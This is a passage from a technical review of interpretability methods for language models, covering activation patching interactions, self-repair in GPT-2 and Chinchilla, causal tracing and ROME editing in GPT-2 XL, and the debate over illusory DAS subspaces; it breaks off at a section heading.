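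They also describe a slightly larger imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. When the altered prompt is random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring either word alone doesn't bring back the answer. A researcher who used only denoising would correctly identify the neuron but not learn how it gets its input.

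### GPT-2's heads in both directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The altered prompt in each pair keeps the sentence template but uses three unrelated names, so no name repeats. The table shows the average effects of some of the circuit's heads on the logit difference, and their ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
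|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
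| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising hides much of the OR-like part of the circuit. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and they rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Head 9.6, a name mover, even appears to work against the right answer when measured by noising.

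Denoising misses most of the early heads. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. These heads help the S-inhibition heads find the repeated name. In a run where no name repeats, restoring one of them apparently isn't enough to start that process. Ranking heads by the pure effect to avoid the interaction would therefore remove about a third of the circuit.

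The pure effects also vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation is larger than the size of the average effect.

We cannot tell from a head's interaction which other components are involved. To find them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads at the same time from the altered prompt and compared the damage with the sum of the separate effects. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine early heads, each head mattered less once the other was patched, as we would expect in a chain. The results for the backup heads were less consistent. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative interactions, but their effects hardly changed when the name movers were patched. Head 11.2, which normally hurts the answer by 0.36 logits, helped it by 0.24 instead.

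The same comparison works for whole groups of heads. Patching the circuit's 26 heads from the altered prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.75, whereas patching all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers it by 1.44, so the combined drop is 2.52 smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. The outside heads therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is knocked out. A faithfulness score measures only the first of these effects, since it knocks out the outside heads and leaves the circuit intact.

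Interactions can also make a group of components matter more than the sum of their individual effects. In another GPT-2 task, the prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the network should prefer endings above 32. Removing MLP layer 1 alone lowers this preference by 0.374 logits and removing layer 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum, which suggests that each layer partly compensates for the other's removal. In general, the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate noising effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more, so single-component scores are not enough to predict it.

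### When the interaction is small

How much noising and denoising scores disagree depends heavily on the altered prompt. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores (1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) is 0.919 when the altered prompt only swaps the two names, but 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation is 0.15. For the gender bias task of Vig and colleagues, who had assumed no interaction, the correlation is 0.603.

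Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a bound. Let δM be the change in the site's output between the two prompts, δB the change in what bypasses it, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final logit difference. The four runs put the residual stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram, then

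interaction = δMᵀ H δB
|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K,

where K is the greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram. The interaction must be small if the prompt change barely moves the site, if it barely moves the bypass, or if the rest of the network is nearly linear in between. In the AND example, m and b each change by 1 along separate directions and the mixed second derivative of m · b is 1, which gives the interaction of +1 exactly. When the researchers moved the patched states of six IOI heads gradually from their original to their altered values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula suggests.

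Choosing similar prompts can leave part of the mechanism untested. As we saw earlier, prompts that only swap the names hide heads that merely detect the repetition. With these prompts, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which previously ranked second. The interaction becomes small partly because the experiment no longer tests what these heads do.

The bound also explains why a common kind of test model usually doesn't reveal the problem. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers with known circuits. It stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. As a result, a patch usually changes the output by the same amount whatever the bypass contains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction at any site for any pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such programs. A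 search method that treats noising and denoising as equivalent could therefore do well on these programs and still fail on GPT-2.

### Self-repair

Backup name movers are one instance of self-repair, in which later components compensate when an earlier one is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all later layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and the later layers recompute.

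For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. After they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, because the remaining 30% is usually enough to reveal an important component.

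Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might cause backup behaviour. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so a network with spare components would do better. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a general explanation, because their model was trained without it and still repaired itself.

After an ablation, a head that has only become less opposed to the correct answer can look like a backup that has taken over the ablated component's role. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head's contribution rose when the three name movers in GPT-2 small were ablated. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total rise, because without the name movers they have less to suppress and so work against the correct answer less.

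Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Part of the repair comes from the final normalization and involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. A few neurons in the last MLP layer also do much of the repair by opposing less strongly, as the negative name movers do,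 but these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

They also speculated about the reason for it. Perhaps the current state is a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error, so a later head would do whatever job an earlier head had left undone. The backup heads support this idea, because they start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups, which is evidence against it.

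Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does follow one rule. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to graded values, with λ = 1 for the normal state, λ = −1 for the state on the paired statement and λ = 0 for the point halfway between. Then they measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. A component that switches on when it is needed would stay flat and then jump. Most of them instead followed a straight line,

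E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a slope γ reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. For 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that the component opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. Lines they had fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

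If this is right, nothing in the network detects damage and responds to it. The opposition is there all along, and ablation removes part of what it was opposing. The rule would also help explain why faithfulness scores vary so much with the type of ablation, because setting a component to zero or to its mean corresponds to a different λ for every prompt. Still, the evidence covers one true-or-false task and one old circuit, and the researchers chose their 81 candidates for output weights related to truth or falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here, far below the earlier estimate, perhaps because swapping a neuron's state for its counterpart doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. The rule accounts well for one kind of self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda's noisier picture of self-repair on ordinary text may also be correct.

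### States that single patches never reach

An explanation of a circuit usually combines effects that researchers measured one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which explanations such measurements can rule out. They answer that the measurements cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same output at every internal state the experiment reaches, even if the hypotheses make different predictions at other states.

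Suppose site A feeds site B, and both have the value 0 on the base prompt. If B copies A, then b = a in any run where we don't intervene on B. The output is a + b under one hypothesis and a + b + a(b − a) under a rival hypothesis.

| Intervention | a | b | First hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its base value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

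The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, and single patches produce only states where one of these conditions holds. Single patches therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, however many are run, but one run that sets both sites can.

The problem grows with the number of sites. Suppose the sites affect each other linearly and the output can be any polynomial of degree at most d in k sites. Such a polynomial has C(d+k, k) independent terms, where C counts combinations, but single patches can determine only 1 + kd of them. For cubic polynomials, single patches determine 7 of 10 terms with two sites and 16 of 56 with five, leaving 30% and 71.4% undetermined.

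Real connections are not exactly linear, so single patches do not miss these interactions completely. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches always gave some evidence of every cubic term, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that single patches should miss was more than ten times larger, in mean square, at states reached by patching both sites than at states reached by patching one.

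They then measured the departure from additivity directly. Let u be a replacement output for an S-inhibition head and v a replacement output for a name mover, with 0 for a head's own output on the base prompt. Writing Y(u, v) for the logit difference with both outputs set, their four-run contrast is

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

T has the same form as the interaction above, but it compares two particular heads instead of one head and everything else. If T is zero, changing the S-inhibition head does not change the name mover's effect. An ordinary patch of the name mover gives Y(0, v). An ordinary patch of the S-inhibition head gives neither Y(u, 0) nor Y(u, v), because the name mover recomputes its output, so single-site studies leave out both of these runs.

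Kadu and colleagues computed T at 256 states for each of 31 combinations of a prompt and a pair of heads from the IOI circuit. The median root mean square of T was 0.00709 logits, and the median ratio of the root mean square to the name mover's typical effect was 2.62%. Deviations at single states were larger, with a median worst case of 17.4%. So in a typical case, a researcher could reuse the name mover's measured effect after changing the S-inhibition head, with only a small error on average.

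Single patches could not have established this. A cubic model fitted to them predicted T with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and hence what they output. The experiment fixes the name mover's output, which blocks this effect, so it tests only whether the rest of the network adds the two outputs together. The near-additivity is therefore compatible with the interaction of 1.236 logits for S-inhibition head 8.6, because that measurement allows the name movers' outputs to change.

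The analysis was also exploratory, because Kadu and colleagues chose it after seeing the data. They repeated it on 24 new prompts with limits registered in advance, and T stayed below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the name mover's effect in all eight sentence templates. The 0.10-logit limit is generous, at more than ten times the earlier median. A planned comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because only 111 of 268 control measurements rose clearly above rounding error. The overall finding remains exploratory under the registered rules.

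### Removing the interaction or reporting it

The simplest remedy is to patch in both directions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) traces incomplete circuits to OR gates that standard searches only partly detect, and combines noising with denoising to find the missing components. Given the GPT-2 results, this should recover many heads that either direction alone would miss. It may still miss a backup that stays inactive until a particular group of heads fails.

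In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for such backups by ablating each head twice, first in the intact network and then after removing a chosen group. They rank heads by how much their effect grows. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact network, so telling them apart requires a second measurement of this kind. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the removed group, and measuring it takes only a few runs per head instead of one for every subset.

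On the IOI task, with the three name movers removed, Gong and colleagues' ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact network. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The ranking's success therefore depended on removing the name movers in particular. It is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by a similar procedure and because the researcher must know which group to remove.

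Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping interventions closer to normal operation, either by freezing the final rescaling or by avoiding zero ablation. This removes one artefact of ablation but leaves the interactions between heads and neurons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues doubt that any method other than searching through combinations of components is guaranteed to control for all these interactions, and such a search is impossible in a large model. They advise researchers to report the interaction as a finding in its own right.

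I think this is the better default, as long as readers don't treat the interaction as a complete diagnosis. A study that already uses noising can compute the interaction with one more patched run per site and prompt pair. A large value means that the site has no single share of the effect, and its sign suggests whether to look for a backup or a partner. A small value doesn't rule out dependence on other components. Backup head 10.2, for example, has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 logits once the name movers are removed.

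## Facts in GPT-2 XL: where patching finds them and where editing works

The answer to an IOI prompt is one of the names in it, but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", the network has to get "Seattle" from its weights. Meng and colleagues used patching to find those weights in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They then rewrote some of the weights to check the result.

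### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that corrupts the base run with random noise instead of an altered prompt. Meng and colleagues added noise to the embedding of every token of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored the state at one token and one layer from the undisturbed source run and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every token and layer, using ten noise samples per prompt.

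Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single late-layer state at the last token of the prompt could recover much of this loss, which is unsurprising because the network reads its answer from there. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject could also do this, even though that state comes long before the network's output. The effect there peaked around layer 15, at 8.7 points according to the main text and about 6.5 according to the appendix, or between a third and a half of the total.

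Because the residual stream at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers have added, this result doesn't single out a component. Restoring the output of one MLP layer at a time generally had negligible effects, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP layers centred on layer 17 recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered at most 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention layers had a larger effect than MLP layers.

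In another experiment, they restored the residual stream at the last subject token but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Restoring an early layer then had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer still worked. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this contrast. Early states seem to depend on the middle MLP layers to affect the answer. However, the frozen layers also write outputs computed from a noised subject, and these outputs alone could move the model away from the correct answer.

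Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorised information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

An MLP layer computes a hidden state x from the residual stream, and a matrix W turns x into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one entry:

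1. Take as the key k the layer's average hidden state at the last subject token, over 50 random beginnings of a text that end with the subject.
2. Search for an output t that makes the network give the new answer when the layer produces it at that token, while the network's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" stay about the same.
3. Replace W by W′ = W + abᵀ, where a = t − Wk and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The matrix C records how hidden states usually vary, estimated on Wikipedia text.

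Since b·k = 1, the new matrix gives W′k = t. For any other hidden state x, the edit adds (b·x)a, which is always a multiple of a, so the edit is called "rank one". The choice of b keeps this addition small for typical hidden states.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited network gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time on the prompt used for the edit and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at the 18th layer, close to the layers with the largest MLP effects in tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But if any middle layer could store any fact, as they conjectured, a successful edit shows only that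 a layer can hold the new fact, and the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

### A different altered prompt and a different measure

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing with 145 pairs of matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The altered run used the other prompt of the pair instead of noise. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with matched prompts and was two to five times lower across window sizes.

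Changing the measure shifted the effect toward other tokens. The table gives the ratio of the MLP layers' summed effect at the last subject token to their summed effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Altered run | Measured in probability | Measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise, the last subject token matters more than the middle ones if we measure probability, but less if we measure the logit difference. This is probably largely because the same shift in logits can change a probability by very different amounts. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the altered run has a logit difference of −3.5. A patch that adds 2 raises the probability of the right answer by 15 points, and one that adds 4 raises it by 59. Doubling the effect on the logits nearly quadruples the effect on the probability, so probability exaggerates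 how much more one site matters than another.

Restoring several layers together has a similar effect. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak with noise was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window keeps noised information from flowing between its layers, or that the layers do something together that none does alone. In either case, the peak reflects the whole window, so a researcher can't attribute it to the middle layer.

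The reason noise and matched prompts disagree is less certain. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, so its mechanisms stop working properly. Their evidence comes from the IOI task. On ordinary prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name for the other one, the name movers kept this pattern with the names exchanged. After noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after the swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so noise had damaged something besides the information those heads carry. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and did not repeat the test on facts.

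Noise also removes more information than a matched prompt does. Patching between two matched prompts misses whatever they have in common, as with the IOI prompts that both repeat a name. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" both name a political leader and call for a country as the answer. Noise on the subject can erase this shared information too, so part of the peak at the middle layers may reflect what kind of thing the subject is, which a matched prompt would correctly exclude.

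For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, however, matched prompts concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did. Results also depend on the strength of the noise. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings had too little effect to trace anything. Zhang and Nanda found that with noise only slightly below the original level, the network can still recover the right answer.

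### Do traced layers make better targets?

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each through the network's 28 layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time. For many facts the trace peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene. Then they used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers in turn. Their rewrite score is

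(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer, so 1 means that the edited network is certain of it.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all facts and layers, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

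The 94.7% mostly reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores hardly varied within a layer, which left little for the tracing effect to predict. The results for paraphrases are more informative because success varied much more. There the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also found little connection between tracing effects and edit success in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, when using tracing effects from the last subject token only, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

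They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. Erasing a fact or strengthening it made little difference. The closest match was training the network to give the right answer even when the subject is noised. This has no practical use, but it gives the edit the same input and goal as a tracing patch. Even then, the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in edit success.

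Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that tracing effects were strong and edits worked well in the middle layers at the last subject token. Both results can hold, because a pattern in the averages does not mean that facts with early traces are easier to edit in early layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped show the importance of the last subject token, but they advise against using it to choose a layer.

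Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies the side effects of editing in a two-layer transformer. Tracing gave the first MLP layer the higher score, so the edits targeted that layer. The score is weak support for this choice, and with only two layers it is easy to try editing each one.

### Carrying, storing and changing

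The disagreement comes from conflating three claims about the middle layers. One is that a state carries information about the fact, in the sense that copying the state into a damaged run helps restore the answer. Causal tracing tests this claim directly, for the kind of damage the researcher chose.

Saying that a layer stores the fact is a further claim, because it means that the layer's weights turn a representation of the subject into one of the answer. A layer's output remains in the residual stream, so every later state at that token can carry the answer even if the later layers contributed nothing. The experiment with frozen MLP outputs comes closest to testing storage, but it covers ranges of layers and averages over facts.

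Finally, an edit tests the claim that changing a layer changes the answer. The edit can succeed at a layer that had no part in producing the old answer, if the layer's new output outweighs what the rest of the network supplies. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so.

### A patch along one direction as an edit to the weights

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how such an edit can succeed. Let u_A be an MLP layer's hidden state at the last subject token of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and u_B its counterpart for "The Colosseum is in". Patching from B into A along a direction v of length one changes the layer's output by

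((u_B − u_A)·v) Wv.

The edit W + abᵀ changes it by (b·u_A)a. If we set a to the expression above and choose any b with b·u_A = 1, the two changes are identical. So every patch along one direction of the hidden state has a matching rank-one edit for that prompt and token.

A toy layer with three hidden units shows why the layer need not hold the fact. Its output is the third unit, and a positive output favours "Rome". Let the hidden states be u_A = (1, 0, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and u_B = (0, 1, 0) for the Colosseum. The output is 0 for both landmarks, so it contains no information about either city. Patching along v = (−2, 1, 2)/3 gives the hidden state (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) and the output 2/3. The matching edit has a = 2/3 and can use b = (1, 0, 0), which changes W from (0, 0, 1) to (2/3, 0, 1). The output is now 2/3 for the Eiffel Tower and still 0 for the Colosseum. The edit needed only a hidden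 state specific to the Eiffel Tower and an output that later layers respond to.

Real MLP layers can usually meet both conditions. The residual stream carries the subject through the layers, so most hidden states differ between subjects, and W can write in any direction of the stream. The hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, so at least three quarters of its directions have no effect on W's output, like the first two units in the toy layer. A patch can take the difference between the subjects from these directions and produce its effect through the others.

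Makelov and colleagues found such patches in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they used DAS to find a direction that turned one answer into the other. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but patching the layer's whole hidden state had a negligible effect, as did patching only the part of the direction that W doesn't ignore. When they turned the patches into permanent edits, which act at every token instead of one, the results barely changed.

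A patch can only approximate a ROME edit. An ordinary patch is too weak because its direction v has length one. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed v to have any length and replaced the hidden state x with x − (v·x)v, which adds −(v·x)Wv to the output. They chose v so that Wv points along a and the added term is as close as possible to the edit's. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions were very similar in direction, rewrite score and overall disturbance to the network. Without the part of v that W maps to zero, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

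This is a good explanation of why edits succeed at so many layers. It does not prove that the edited layers don't store the fact, because the same algebra applies to a layer that stores it. The 18th layer, where Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best, is also outside the range of close agreement, and Makelov and colleagues did not test whether related facts changed as they should.

### One pair of facts and an empty algorithm

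In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), members of the group that developed DAS, object to the fact patches because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and evaluated on the same pair. Such an experiment can test only the algorithm "return the source's answer". Any patch that produces the source's answer agrees with that algorithm, so a perfect score isn't evidence of what the direction represents. They expect that many directions would pass this test and that few would work for facts outside the training pair.

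A more informative hypothesis would be that the direction holds the city where a landmark stands. A researcher would fit the direction on many landmarks and test it on others. If the hypothesis is right, a patch from the Colosseum should change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" but not that to "The Eiffel Tower is made of".

I think the objection is right about what these patches can show. Without tests on other facts, they don't support a variable reading, and failing to localise a fact with them isn't evidence that DAS fails when used properly. The objection weakens the explanation of editing much less. ROME also fits each edit to a single fact, so a direction fitted to a single pair is a fair comparison. The exact match between a patch and an edit holds for any direction, however it was found. The approximation in layers 20 to 35 starts from ROME's edits and doesn't use DAS.

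## Subspaces whose effect the network may not itself produce

Makelov and colleagues fitted each of their fact patches to a single pair of facts, so those patches are weak evidence about DAS in normal use. Their example from the IOI task is stronger evidence, because one learned direction also worked on names and sentence templates not used in training. They concluded that patching a subspace can make a network behave as if a variable had changed, even when the network doesn't use that subspace to carry the variable. They call this an interpretability illusion, a label the group behind DAS rejects.

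### A direction made of two useless parts

A linear network with three hidden units shows the mechanism. It turns an input number x into the hidden state and output

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if moving the state along it never changes the output. A direction is dormant if swapping its value between ordinary inputs hardly changes the output, but setting it to some other value would. Whether a direction is dormant therefore depends on which inputs count as ordinary. In this network, the first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant.

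Suppose we patch from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1.

| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first or second unit alone has no effect, but patching along their sum works as well as patching the third unit. The projections of the two states on this direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Replacing the first projection with the second adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The two inputs differ along this direction only because the first unit's value differs, but the patch writes half of that difference into the second unit, where it affects the output.

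More generally, let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length one and at right angles. If Δ is the difference between the two states and w holds the output weights, patching along (d + m)/√2 changes the output by

½ (d·Δ)(w·m).

Here that is ½ · 4 · 2 = 4, the full distance from 1 to 5.

### MLP layer 8 in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, MLP layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers that receive this signal. The original circuit study found that the layer contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a single direction carrying the position signal at the final token, once in this layer's 3,072 hidden units and once in the residual stream after layer 8.

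Each patch exchanged states between two prompts that differ only in the order of the names in the first clause. A successful patch should therefore give the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, the higher logit. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. The last column gives the share of patches after which the wrong name had the higher logit.

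| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of the MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

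To get the connected part of the MLP direction, they removed everything that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by some later component, so for the residual stream direction they kept the part that lies in the 192-dimensional subspace, out of 768 dimensions, that the name movers' queries can read.

Copying everything the MLP layer computes makes the right answer slightly more likely. Copying one direction within it removes almost half of the logit difference, and most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part, even though that part has no effect by itself. On ordinary prompts, the order of the names is much clearer along the disconnected part than along the connected one. This matches the toy network, with the connected part roughly dormant.

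The residual-stream direction loses little of its effect when reduced to its connected part. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write along the learned direction, as expected if it carries their signal.

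They expect many MLP layers between two communicating components to contain misleading directions of this kind. As with the fact patches, such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about the task. The hidden units only have to vary with the signal, and the output matrix has to be able to write along the direction the later component reads. Consistent with this, they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

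Makelov and colleagues also discuss a different explanation for the results. The layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position to the name movers but have opposite effects. Patching the whole layer would change both, so their effects would cancel, while patching one direction would change only one of them. They consider this explanation less likely because strong effects would have to cancel almost exactly, probably in many layers, and because random weights produce the same result.

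### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. One of their arguments is geometric. On real inputs, a network reaches only some of its possible hidden states. In the toy network, the states it reaches are the multiples of (1, 0, 1). Nothing in training forces these states to be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore, so even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. If a disconnected part were enough to make a direction illusory, many ordinary patches of single neurons would be illusory too.

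They also argue that the toy network has more than one correct description. We can describe its hidden state with the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) instead of the three units. The output is then x − x + x. The first axis carries the input to the output, the second cancels it, and the third carries it again. The first axis is the supposedly illusory direction, which in this description carries the signal just as the third axis does.

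A different rotation reverses the roles, as Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged. With the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3, the state on input x has the coordinates x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0, and the output weights are √2, 0 and √3. The first axis, which is the "illusory" direction, now carries the whole signal, while the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third unit is a mixture of the second and third axes.

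They object that the GPT-2 experiment found almost nothing. The MLP direction changed the answer in 4.2% of patches, on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time. By comparison, DAS reached an IIA of around 85% in the Alpaca study, even when the task changed. They also distrust the percentage fall in the logit difference as a measure of a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the network still gives the same answer. They add that differences in how activations vary along two directions are correlations, which cannot show what causes the output.

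### Rescaling the connected part

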